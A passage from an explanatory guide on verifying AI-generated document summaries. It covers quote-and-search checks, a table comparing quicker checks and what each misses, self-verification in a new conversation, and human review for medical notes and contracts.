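A reader who has the document can ask the model to quote the passage that supports each claim in its summary, then search the document for the quoted words. This quickly exposes unsupported claims. If the document never mentions firefighters but the model offers a quotation about them, the search will find no match.

A quotation may be real but not support the claim, just as Dassen and colleagues' models often cited the wrong document, so checking that the words appear in the source is not enough. A model could cite the sentence about two weeks as support for "two months", and a reader who only confirmed that the sentence exists would miss the contradiction. Some faithful claims, such as "400 items", also have no single supporting passage.

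Other checks take less time but catch less.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the document's last sentence before asking for a summary | A failed upload | A file that arrived with pages missing from the middle |
| Look up every name, number and date | Most errors like "two months" | Causal claims and other overstatements made from the source's own words |
| Ask for a second summary in a new conversation and compare the two | Details that the model invents differently each time | Errors that the model repeats |
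| Tell the model to write "not mentioned" where the source is silent | Gaps that a form or template would otherwise tempt it to fill | Additions that no heading asked for |

A model can also check its own summary, as in Chain of Verification. This works best in a new conversation that contains only the document and the claims, so that the wording of the earlier answer has less influence. The model may still misread the same passage twice. For a medical note or a contract, a person has to compare each sentence with the source, as the doctors did for Tortus AI, and read the source to find what the summary left out.
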